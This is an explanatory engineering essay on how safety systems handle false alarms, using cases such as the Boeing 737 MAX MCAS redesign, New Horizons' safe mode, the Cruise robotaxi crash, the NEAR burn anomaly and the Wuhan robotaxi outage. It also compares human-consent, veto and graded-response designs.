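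Voting also doesn't help when every sensor is working but something harmless looks like the hazard. Sunlight or the flame of a welder's torch can set off a flame detector, and three detectors facing the same torch will all give the same false alarm. In Control Global's *The philosophy of fire alarms and safety* (2024), an engineer asks about a plan to shut down a whole process area when detectors confirm a fire in a distant control building. Béla Lipták, a safety consultant, replies that the designers should first rule out a malfunctioning sensor, such as a dusty one, and should also make sure the shutdown would be safe, because turning off cooling can cause a problem as bad as the fire or worse. This is one expert's advice rather than a measurement, but it explains why designers often check a signal in ways other than voting.

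### Checking a signal over time and against other evidence

The simplest method is the persistence check. Suppose software reads a sensor every 10 milliseconds and random noise gives a false positive in 1% of readings. A system that acts on every positive reading would have about 86,000 false alarms a day. If it waited for five positive readings in a row, it would have about one every three years, but it would respond 40 milliseconds later.

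Real noise is seldom so random. A jolt can hold a switch closed for several readings, as it did on Mars Polar Lander. Requiring five readings would probably have rejected that jolt, but it would have taken at least 40 of the 50 milliseconds the lander had to stop its engines. A strict persistence check also doesn't help when a sensor is permanently wrong, and it can miss a real hazard if the signal flickers, because each gap restarts the count.

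A plausibility limit rejects readings that the machine could not physically produce, such as a tank temperature that jumps 200 degrees in a hundredth of a second. It adds almost no delay. However, limits based on ordinary operation may reject the readings that matter most. A filter based on normal flying, for example, might have treated the dive of the F-16 with the unconscious pilot as a sensor fault. Plausibility limits also let through wrong readings that look normal.

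Arming windows use knowledge of when an event can happen. Mercury's rule blocked a false cutoff signal during about 93% of the planned burn. A window has no drawback while it is open, but when it is closed, the machine cannot respond automatically to a real event. Designers therefore need some other protection for that period, such as NASA's manual abort command.

A window works only if the software checks the signal afresh when the window opens. Clearing stored signals on every cycle ensures this, but Mars Polar Lander's software lacked the line of code to do it. Clearing also discards a real signal that appears briefly and then stops. This does not matter for touchdown, because a lander on the ground keeps pressing on its legs, but it would matter for a smoke detector that detected a fire and was then destroyed by it.

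The strongest check compares the signal with a different physical quantity, as the Apollo crews did when they checked a warning lamp against the acceleration they could feel. A fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to produce a matching error in another. But the second quantity may change later than the first, or hardly change at all in a small accident. In a gas leak, for example, the pressure in a large pipe may stay nearly constant long after a gas detector has responded. A system that waits for both measurements will be as slow as the slower one, and it will miss hazards that only one of them can show.

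### The redesign of MCAS

Boeing had to apply several of these methods at once to the 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

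The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft, reviewed the original design and its replacement (FAA, 2020). The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one, so if that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could counter this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing a switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still read high, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, regardless of where the stabiliser already was. After several commands, the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

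On the Lion Air aircraft, a repaired replacement sensor was 21 degrees out, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. The crew of the previous flight had met the same problem, switched off the electric stabiliser trim and landed safely, but did not report the fault. The Indonesian investigators made 89 findings and named no single cause. According to Bellamy's (2019) summary of their report, the crash resulted from a combination of the misaligned sensor, poor reporting and training, weak oversight of certification and flaws in the design of MCAS. Their evidence still supports comparing the two sensors, because almost any comparison would have caught an error that large.

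The aircraft had a message to warn pilots of such a disagreement, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that crews found it harder to document the faulty sensor without the message. The investigators also criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS.

The evidence on the Ethiopian crash was less complete when the FAA published its review in November 2020, because the inquiry was still open and the agency had to rely on preliminary and interim reports. The FAA had grounded the aircraft type in March 2019, after satellite tracking resembled the Lion Air data and wreckage showed that the crashed plane was in a configuration where MCAS could operate. In the review, it treated a false reading from a single sensor as the common link between the crashes.

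In the new design, the flight computers compare both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns off MCAS and a related function, Speed Trim, for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees so that normal sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage would not disable MCAS needlessly. A wider limit would let more wrong readings through.

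When the two sensor readings are close enough to pass, the software takes the median of those readings and its own previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 7, the software uses 3. This keeps a small oscillation in one sensor from reaching MCAS.

The new software also prevents MCAS from starting unless the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. A sensor that was already reading high at that point cannot start MCAS. But if the aircraft really is at a high angle of attack then, MCAS will not respond until the angle falls below the threshold and rises above it again.

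Boeing added a persistence check between the two flight computers to guard against faults in the computers themselves. Each computer recalculates the other's stabiliser commands and takes over if the results differ for a total of one second. A counter goes up when the results differ and down when they agree, so an intermittent fault can still add up to a second. The message about disagreeing sensors, now standard on every aircraft, appears after a longer delay, when the readings have differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 continuous seconds.

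Two sensors can show that something is wrong, but not which of them is wrong. Boeing accepted that limitation and had the software switch MCAS off when the sensors disagree. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that this is safe because pilots do not need either MCAS or Speed Trim to fly the aircraft. The FAA requires MCAS in the design because the 737 MAX would not meet the handling rules without it, but accepts losing it for the rest of a flight after a fault. If a machine needed the automatic response to survive, switching it off at the first disagreement would be much harder to defend, and a third sensor would be worth its cost.

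The new MCAS still relies on a single sensor only when the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other and discards its reading. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If it did happen, MCAS could make one nose-down command of at most 2.5 degrees, and could not make another until the angle of attack fell again.

This limit matters as much as the comparison of sensors. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and a separate limit switches it off before the stabiliser moves too far for the pilots to keep the aircraft level with the column alone. Comparing the sensors makes an activation more likely to be justified, which raises p in the decision rule from the first section. Limiting the response reduces the harm from an unjustified activation, which lowers C_false. Leeham News points out that Boeing had to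 change little to make a false activation harmless.

Designers cannot always limit a response in this way. Software can move a stabiliser by a smaller amount, but it cannot partly jettison an escape tower or partly shut down an engine at touchdown. For those actions, all protection against a false alarm has to come from the checks made beforehand.

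## The cases for a human decision and for reduced operation

Automatic checks can use only the evidence that designers thought to collect. Some engineers therefore want a person to decide before a machine does anything irreversible. Others would keep the machine working in a reduced mode, because many machines have nowhere safe to stop. Neither group accepts automatic shutdown as the default. NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto offers evidence for both positions.

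### What a person can add

On 4 July 2015, ten days before New Horizons was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded because it was compressing stored data and writing the flyby commands to permanent memory at the same time. When monitoring software stopped detecting the main computer's regular "heartbeat" signal, it put the backup computer in charge and switched the spacecraft to safe mode. New Horizons dropped its current commands, spun slowly and waited for instructions from Earth, as Bowman (2023) recounts in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*.

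NASA found no hardware or software fault on the spacecraft and traced the incident to a timing flaw in the command sequence. The alarm correctly indicated that the computer had stopped responding, but wrongly suggested that it had failed. The onboard rules could not distinguish an overloaded computer from a broken one. Engineers worked out the cause from telemetry, found the main computer in working order and returned control to it for the flyby.

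The mission's leaders also gave up 30 of the 496 observations planned from then until the end of the close approach, according to Lakdawalla's (2015) briefing notes, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*. None of the 30 was essential, and the leaders preferred to spend the time preparing for the flyby, a choice no onboard rule could have made.

Supporters of human decisions want the machine to protect itself in a way that people can reverse, and to leave anything more drastic to people.

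### Four forms of control, and what silence means in each

A system that needs human consent before acting reports an alarm, proposes a response and waits. In slower emergencies, Apollo's system lit a lamp and left the crew to decide whether to abort. If nobody answers, the system does not act, so a false alarm does no harm but a real hazard continues.

A system with a veto window announces what it will do and does it after a set delay unless someone objects, rather than waiting for approval. Many gas fire-extinguishing systems sound a warning before they release the gas, and a person in the room can hold a button to stop the release. If nobody responds, the system acts even when the alarm is false.

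A person who sets an inhibit in advance decides before any alarm occurs, so nobody has to respond when one comes. For example, F-16 pilots can switch off their automatic ground-collision system, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this option made them trust it more. If someone forgets to remove an inhibit, a real hazard may later get no response, so inhibits should expire automatically where possible.

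In remote confirmation, the machine enters a holding state without permission, then contacts an operator elsewhere for instructions, as New Horizons did on 4 July. If nobody answers, it stays in that state for as long as it can. A spacecraft with a nuclear power source can wait for days, but a hovering drone can wait only minutes before its battery runs out.

Consent and a veto window differ only in what happens when the person doesn't respond, so designers can use the first section's threshold to choose between them. If the machine should act on an alarm when no person is available, it should have a veto window. Otherwise, it should require consent.

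This assumes that people are equally likely to be silent whether the alarm is true or false. The assumption fails when a pilot is unconscious, because unconsciousness causes both the hazard and the silence. NASA's *HR-39* requires crewed spacecraft to be able to perform, without help from Earth, functions whose loss would be catastrophic. Its rationale extends this to cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated.

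When a person does answer, the benefit depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose they misjudge a share e of alarms, true and false alike, and that waiting for them costs nothing. Their expected cost per alarm is

e × [p × C_miss + (1 − p) × C_false]

If an alarm has a 9% chance of being true and missing a hazard is ten times as harmful as a needless response, always acting and always ignoring the alarm each lose about 0.9 units per alarm on average. A person who is wrong with probability e loses 1.81e, which is better than both if they are wrong less than half the time. If missing the hazard is 1,000 times as harmful, as in the reactor example, always acting still loses about 0.9 units, and the person must be wrong less than 1% of the time to do better. Human judgment therefore helps most when acting and ignoring the alarm have similar expected losses, which high stakes alone do not guarantee.

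### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI used to run critical infrastructure or screen job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

The people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. They must also be able to intervene in a high-risk AI system's operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

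These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws.

For most systems, the article requires only that a person be able to stop the machine, which is weaker than requiring consent. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The stopping clause presupposes that a safe state exists and contains no rule for a system that stops itself needlessly. The power to override or reverse outputs might cover that case if a court counted an automatic shutdown as an output.

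### When people are too slow

The main objection to human control is that people may not respond in time. A radio signal took almost nine hours to travel from New Horizons near Pluto to Earth and back. Mars Polar Lander had 50 milliseconds to cut its engines after touchdown, which is too little time for even an astronaut on board to react.

Supporters of a human decision reply that they want a person to decide only on the irreversible step. The machine can immediately slow down, isolate a component or enter a holding state, which gives the person time to make that decision. This is a good answer where a holding state exists and lasts long enough. A lander 40 metres above the surface can't wait for a person, so its designers have to make the decision in advance.

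### Working in a reduced mode

Engineers who favour reduced operation object to a choice between full operation and none. Their argument starts with machines such as aeroplanes and spacecraft. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues define its safe condition as a circle that it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. A spacecraft can use a safe orbit in the same way.

One proposal is a graded response. From mildest to most severe, the machine can log the alarm and carry on, reduce its speed or load, switch to a backup, pause its task or, as a last resort, shut down. Each step is more disruptive than the one before if the alarm is false, but prevents more harm if it is true.

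The table uses invented figures for a machine where ignoring a true alarm leads to a loss of 100. If a step causes a loss of c on a false alarm and prevents a share s of the loss on a true one, its expected loss is (1 − p) × c + p × (1 − s) × 100, where p is the probability that the alarm is true. The last column shows the values of p for which each step has the lowest expected loss.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is true | Best when the chance of a true alarm is |
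|---|---|---|---|
| Log and continue | 0 | 0% | below 2% |
| Reduce speed or load | 1 | 50% | 2% to 6% |
| Switch to a backup | 3 | 80% | 6% to 32% |
| Pause | 10 | 95% | 32% to 80% |
| Shut down | 30 | 100% | above 80% |

A machine that can only continue or shut down should ignore an alarm that has a 9% chance of being true, at an expected loss of 9. Switching to a backup reduces the expected loss to about 4.5, because the machine can respond to a doubtful alarm without the larger loss of a shutdown.

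An autonomous system that is unsure can gather more evidence before it changes course. Duracz, Chandy and colleagues (2020), in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern*, describe a drone that must avoid no-fly zones and finds its position by matching photographs to stored images. The match is poor over cloud-covered water. If the drone cannot be confident of staying clear of the zones, it first uses some of its limited power to take more photographs or get a satellite fix. If it is still unsure after using the power allotted for this, it changes course. Duracz and colleagues warn that false alarms can still cause needless corrections, or even make a stable system unstable.

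### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance, which saved the F-16 with the unconscious pilot, automatically switches to a simpler backup controller whenever a monitor finds that the main controller's command would make a safe recovery impossible. The main controller can therefore be a complex program that nobody can fully verify.

For example, a car moving at 20 metres per second towards a wall, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, the main controller proposes holding that speed, and the monitor predicts where the car would be one step later. At 28 metres from the wall, the monitor predicts 26 metres, which leaves room to stop, so it allows the command. At 26 metres, it predicts 24, so it rejects the command and the backup controller brakes, stopping the car one metre from the wall.

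In more complicated cases, engineers may not be able to work out every safe position beforehand. The monitor instead simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted position and checks that it ends somewhere safe, such as the aeroplane's circle. If the backup controller cannot find a new safe path, it can follow the last one that passed the check.

The switching rule needs a margin for error. If a wet road reduced the car's braking from 8 to 7 metres per second squared, the car would need almost 29 metres to stop and would hit the wall. A larger margin protects against such errors but makes the backup take over more often when it doesn't need to.

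Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. A false alarm then causes only a brief interruption, but control can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out equipment and jolts passengers. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a set time passing or a person giving approval. Latching handles intermittent faults better, but it makes the interruption after a false alarm longer.

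Hobbs and colleagues add further monitors to prevent wrong interventions. One stops the backup from acting on a failed or outdated sensor reading. Another blocks manoeuvres that would be harmful in the current situation, such as a sudden movement by a robot attached to another robot.

### A formal definition of fail-safe supervision

Sometimes a fault makes it impossible to finish the task. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, separate responses that preserve the task, like the braking above, from fail-safe supervision, which ends it. They define the second mathematically. Let x_k be the vehicle's state at step k, and let σ be its mode, meaning the condition it is in, such as "steering fault". Each mode has a set of safe states, S_σ, which contains a smaller set of minimal risk conditions, M_σ. A control policy is fail-safe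 for that mode if there is a finite number of steps K such that

x_k is in S_σ for every k from 0 to K, and x_k is in M_σ for every k ≥ K

The vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition in finite time, stay safe on the way, and be able to remain there. A car that stops safely on a level crossing meets the first two requirements but not the third, because a train may come.

The definition assumes that the mode σ is known. This is its main weakness in dealing with false alarms, because a policy that is safe for a car with a steering fault may be a poor one for a healthy car on a motorway. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most methods assume ideal fault detection, while real faults are often gradual or ambiguous. They also note that a fail-safe manoeuvre can cause a collision if other drivers behave unexpectedly.

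Their review describes another approach for cases where the mode is uncertain. The vehicle plans for several possibilities at once and starts with actions that suit them all. If a neighbouring car might cut in, the vehicle chooses a speed that leaves room to brake, then waits until the other driver's intention is clear before deciding whether to brake or continue. Engineers mostly use this approach for the behaviour of other road users and rely on fixed fallbacks for internal faults. Planning for several possibilities would also suit a doubtful internal alarm, provided the vehicle has an action that is safe whether or not the fault is real.

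### New Horizons' encounter mode

New Horizons could not orbit Pluto or return for a second attempt. The most valuable observations fell within 22 hours around the closest approach. After the alarm on 4 July, the team needed about 44 hours to get the spacecraft ready for the flyby again. If the spacecraft had responded the same way at closest approach, it would have missed most of the observations it had travelled nine years to make.

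The designers had prepared for this with an encounter mode. According to *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), about 170 onboard rules governed the spacecraft's response to faults. A critical fault normally led to safe mode, but in encounter mode the spacecraft would deal with the fault and continue its observations.

Each observation command had a set time, and both computers held the full sequence in permanent memory. After a reset, the spacecraft could therefore rejoin the sequence at the current time. Recovery took about seven minutes, according to Lakdawalla's notes, so planners repeated each essential observation at least seven minutes later. Some repeats also used a different instrument, as Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*. The team rehearsed the 22 hours in flight in 2012 and most of the nine-day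 sequence in 2013.

According to Bowman, engineers expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault, and most essential observations began three days before closest approach. The team therefore started encounter mode seven days before closest approach, which left time to recover if the spacecraft entered safe mode just before encounter mode began. Encounter mode was due to end two days after the flyby. If the command to leave it failed, a timer would allow the spacecraft to enter safe mode anyway.

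Encounter mode was in effect an inhibit that people set in advance, with an expiry date. It reflected a rise in C_false at Pluto. A needless safe mode during the long cruise meant losing a few days of routine work, but one at Pluto could have made the mission fail in its main purpose. Bowman records no fault during the flyby, so the mission's success does not show how well encounter mode would have handled one.

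### A real fault left running

The main objection to reduced operation is that the alarm may be true. A machine that keeps running can then make the damage worse, and its backup may have the same fault. In the table, the backup prevents 80% of the harm. If a shared fault cut that to 40%, the expected loss for an alarm with a 9% chance of being true would rise from about 4.5 to 8, and slowing down would be better, with an expected loss of about 5.4.

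Supporters reply that reduced operation should have limits. The machine can move to a stronger response if the signs of a fault get worse, and a timer can end the reduced mode if nobody does. These limits help only if the monitor can still detect the fault as it grows. Zheng and colleagues point out that a safety filter is only as reliable as its model, so it can fail when the model leaves out a hazard such as an icy road.

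The New Horizons team also reduced what it would lose if continuing proved to be a mistake. By the end of the encounter sequence, about 99% of the data would exist only on the spacecraft, so a fatal fault would have destroyed nearly all of it. On 12 and 13 July, before the riskiest part of the flyby, the spacecraft sent to Earth a sample of the best observations so far from each instrument.

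## Is the stopped state safe?

Engineers who would stop a system at the first warning expect the stop to do little harm. Those who prefer reduced operation doubt this, so the two groups disagree about C_false, the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Four incidents between 1998 and 2026 show how much that harm can vary, even when the same machine receives the same command.

### Two engines off on a runway

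On 17 January 2019, an All Nippon Airways (ANA) Boeing 787-8 landed at Osaka's Itami airport after a flight from Tokyo. Both engines shut down as the pilots selected reverse thrust to slow the aircraft. The aircraft, with 118 people on board, rolled to a stop about 8,000 feet down the runway and was towed to the gate about 40 minutes later, according to Flying.

ANA concluded that neither engine had failed, as Aviation Week's *ANA finds no engine failure in 787-8 dual shutdown* reports. The engines were probably shut down by an automatic protection against high thrust on one side only, which could swing an aircraft off the runway. AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* cites a Boeing service bulletin suggesting that pilots who select reverse thrust too early can trigger this protection when the engines are healthy. If so, both shutdowns were spurious trips. The public evidence is thin, but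 two healthy engines are very unlikely to stop together by coincidence.

The false alarm led only to a tow and some delay because the aircraft was on the runway, but the same shutdown in flight could have destroyed it. An airliner without engine power glides roughly 15 to 20 feet forward for each foot it descends, so from 1,000 feet it can travel only about three miles. Logic that can shut down engines this way therefore needs an inhibit that stops it from acting in flight, and the inhibit has to be much more reliable than the logic itself.

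Designers could instead block the second shutdown once the first engine is off. That would have left the ANA crew with one engine. But it would also link the two engines' controls, which designers keep separate so that one fault cannot affect both. In Osaka that separation apparently didn't help, because a single action by the pilots affected both engines.

### A robotaxi that moved after stopping

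On a road, a few feet can separate a safe stop from a harmful one. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later published two reviews it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators, and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed the crash.

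The taxi was travelling at about 19 miles per hour and began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit the woman. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The alarm was correct, because there had been a real collision, but the taxi's software misidentified which part of the car had been hit. It inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked nearby objects. The woman was so close that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software concluded that the impact was on the side. The taxi would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but the software ranked a side collision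 as less severe, so the taxi tried to pull over into the outermost lane.

The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. With a correct map, the taxi might have stayed where it was even after misreading the collision. Exponent treated the misreading as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor.

A second wrong diagnosis ended the dragging. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, cites Quinn Emanuel's estimate that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. This part of the incident supports the case for prompt action, because stopping was right even though the software had misidentified the problem.

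Cruise's cars had a graded response to malfunctions, with five levels set by how well the car could still drive:

1. Finish the shift as normal.
2. Complete the trip under tighter limits, then return to base.
3. Pull over at the side of the road.
4. Slow gradually to a stop while steering clear of places such as junctions.
5. Stop quickly in the lane.

This order makes sense if stopping in the lane is the most disruptive response and pulling over is gentler. But if a person is under the car, the order reverses, because stopping in the lane does no further harm and pulling over may kill her. The severity of a response, like its reversibility, depends on the situation.

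The term "minimal risk condition" can make a stopped state sound safer than it is. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another option would reduce it further. He argues that the car should have located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before moving at all.

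The taxi could have waited instead. Remote operators had a video link within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman would have required their approval before it moved. If blocking a lane for half a minute counts as one unit of harm and dragging a person counts as 10,000, waiting is better unless the chance that somebody is under the car is below about 1 in 10,000. The chance was far higher than that because the taxi had just hit an object that its software presumed might be a person.

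To explain why the car did not wait, Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been reacting to complaints about earlier robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. He offers no direct evidence for this inference, but the incentive was real, because a company under pressure to clear the road quickly has a reason to make its cars move in doubtful cases.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driverless systems and described new software that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. After the crash, Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that its old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, which at those rates would produce between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. One event is compatible with the upper end of that range but is not enough to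 confirm the estimate.

Exponent worked for Cruise, and its published analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reviews present the company as favorably as possible. The account of the misread collision is still probably reliable, because it reflects badly on Cruise's software.

### The cost of reaching safe mode

Stopping may not be safe even for a spacecraft far from anything it could hit. On 20 December 1998, NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft, NEAR, was about 238,000 kilometres from the asteroid Eros when it began the first of four engine burns meant to put it into orbit around Eros. The main engine was supposed to run for 15 minutes, but the software stopped it within a fraction of a second.

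Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, traced the shutdown to a false alarm. The software monitored sideways acceleration, a sign that the engine was pushing in the wrong direction, and aborted the burn if the reading exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared. The normal jolt of ignition probably produced more than 0.15. The software averaged four readings over about 40 milliseconds, too short a period to smooth out the jolt. Engineers had recorded a similar jolt during the engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, but had not recognised its importance.

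The review board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during start-up, or at least used a higher threshold or heavier filtering. Ignoring them would have done little harm, because a real sideways acceleration of 0.15 metres per second squared, unnoticed for a full second, would have changed the spacecraft's velocity by only 0.15 metres per second. The burn was meant to add 650 metres per second.

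After the abort, NEAR was supposed to turn its solar panels to the Sun and its antenna towards Earth, and wait. But the script for this lacked a command to pass control from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using fuel. The thrusters began the turn, and the script cut their power 24 seconds after the abort. The wheels could not stop the rotation in time, so the spacecraft turned past the position where its panels would face the Sun.

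The onboard rules then fired the thrusters again to remove the excess rotation. Because of the missing command, the software also used the thrusters to steer, which put some of the rotation back. Other rules switched control between two computers five times, then reached a preset limit and stopped intervening. Without those interruptions, some of the later thruster operations lasted much longer, and the spacecraft probably used most of the lost fuel during this period.

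NEAR was silent for 27 hours. It fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. Low battery voltage also switched off its data recorders, erasing the record that might have explained what happened. The board ran 128 simulations and reproduced roughly the first 47 minutes, but never learned why the onboard software took so long to regain control.

A burn on 3 January 1999 put NEAR on course to reach Eros 13 months late, with enough fuel for its original mission but little or no margin. It later orbited Eros for a year (Santo 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*).

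The abort alone might have done far less harm. Controllers had already loaded commands for a second attempt the next day, to use if they could correct the problem within 24 hours, but the 27 hours of silence ruled that out. They might have missed the opportunity anyway, because they took up to two days to identify the cause of the abort. The attempt to reach safe mode, however, caused all of the fuel loss.

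NEAR eventually settled into a stable condition with a full battery. Its designers had chosen a good safe state, but the route to it was poor. Hoffman and colleagues blamed the missing command on too little review and testing. The definition by Zheng and colleagues requires a machine to stay safe on the way to its minimal risk condition. An estimate of C_false should therefore include losses during the transition. Engineers can easily overlook these because the machine rarely makes the transition.

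### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters reported that a police statement the next day attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said that passengers had left the cars safely and nobody had been hurt. The cause was still under investigation.

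A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped. He said the doors could open, but that some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some people stayed inside for nearly two hours. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

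Internet Info Agency (2026), a less established source, reported rear-end collisions behind stopped cars on an expressway. It cited unnamed experts who thought a broken communication link was the likely cause. On this account, the cars lost contact with the company's systems and carried out their minimal-risk response, which was to stop in the lane.

The theory is plausible, because a lost link would affect many cars at once. But the police statement did not confirm it, and no official finding on the cause appears to have followed. A fault in the driving software could have looked the same from the street. According to Caixin Global's summary, the Wuhan fleet has more than 1,000 cars, so a complete loss of the link should have stopped far more than 100, unless most were off the road or the officer's count was low.

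Whether the cars had a better option than stopping in the lane depends on what failed. If only the link failed, they could still detect their surroundings and steer, and could perhaps have driven slowly to the next exit or the side of the road. In that case, the alarm was right that contact had been lost but was a false sign that the cars could not drive. If the driving software failed, stopping in the lane may have been the only option.

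Within weeks, before the outage had been fully explained, China suspended new licences for "level 4" vehicles, which drive without human help under set conditions. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the suspension prevented companies from expanding or starting new tests, and local governments had to strengthen their safety reviews. It also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. Gioino (2026), in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, adds that companies could not enter more cities.

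By late August, Chinese authorities had also proposed a road safety law with specific rules and responsibilities for autonomous vehicles and their manufacturers. An automatically generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to the outage. Rules on responsibility could give companies a reason to design better stops by making them pay for the harm their cars cause by stopping, but these rules would not by themselves settle what a car should do when it loses contact.

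### Why simultaneous stops do more harm

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) suggests that a fleet-wide failure may be harder for an operator to handle than isolated accidents.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each stops needlessly once every 1,000 hours, so the fleet has one needless stop an hour on average. If the company has ten recovery crews, and each takes 20 minutes to clear a car, a crew will almost always be free. A hundred stops, spread over about four days, would block roads for 2,000 minutes in total.

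If all 100 stops happen at once, the crews clear ten cars every 20 minutes. The last ten cars wait 200 minutes, the average car waits 110, and the total rises to 11,000 car-minutes, which is five and a half times as much obstruction from the same number of stops. The real difference would probably be larger, because stopped cars create traffic that delays the crews, and remote operators have to deal with every car at the same time.

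A regulator who looked only at the number of stops per mile could not tell whether cars were stopping independently or all at once from a shared trigger. Similarly, a low failure rate for individual sensors can hide a common-cause failure. If the cars stopped independently, the chance of 100 being stopped at the same moment would be negligible. An outage on that scale must have a shared cause, such as a network fault, a faulty update or an event in the city, like the power cut that stalled Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in late 2025.

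Companies can reduce this risk by updating cars in small batches, so that a faulty version reaches only part of the fleet. They can also let a car with working sensors keep driving for a while after it loses contact. If different cars waited for different lengths of time before stopping, a short outage would stop only a few of them.

But sometimes the whole fleet ought to stop. If a bad update caused every car to ignore red lights, a delay meant to prevent mass strandings would leave dangerous cars on the road. A company can often avoid this conflict by ending service without stopping cars in their lanes. Koopman criticises Cruise for keeping its fleet running after the October crash. Cruise did not pause driverless operations until 26 October, but it could have done so earlier by letting each car finish its trip and return to base. An orderly withdrawal like this would be too slow for cars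 that ignore red lights, so operators also need a way to stop cars immediately. They should require much stronger evidence before using an immediate stop across a whole fleet.

### Staying put or moving on

Critics of stopping by default cite publicly reported cases in which driverless cars blocked traffic, obstructed emergency crews or left passengers in places that were hard to get out of. They want cars that can follow a police officer's gestures and spoken instructions, and remote staff who can guide a car out of the way. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency responders before the October crash, which gives the critics some support.

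Such cases prove that a stopped car can do harm, but not how often it does, because a car that stops for a minute and drives on without incident rarely makes the news. They also don't show that moving would have been safer. Cruise's taxi moved to clear the road because it had misinterpreted its surroundings, and it dragged the woman as it moved. A car that interprets gestures and speech has more ways to make this kind of mistake.

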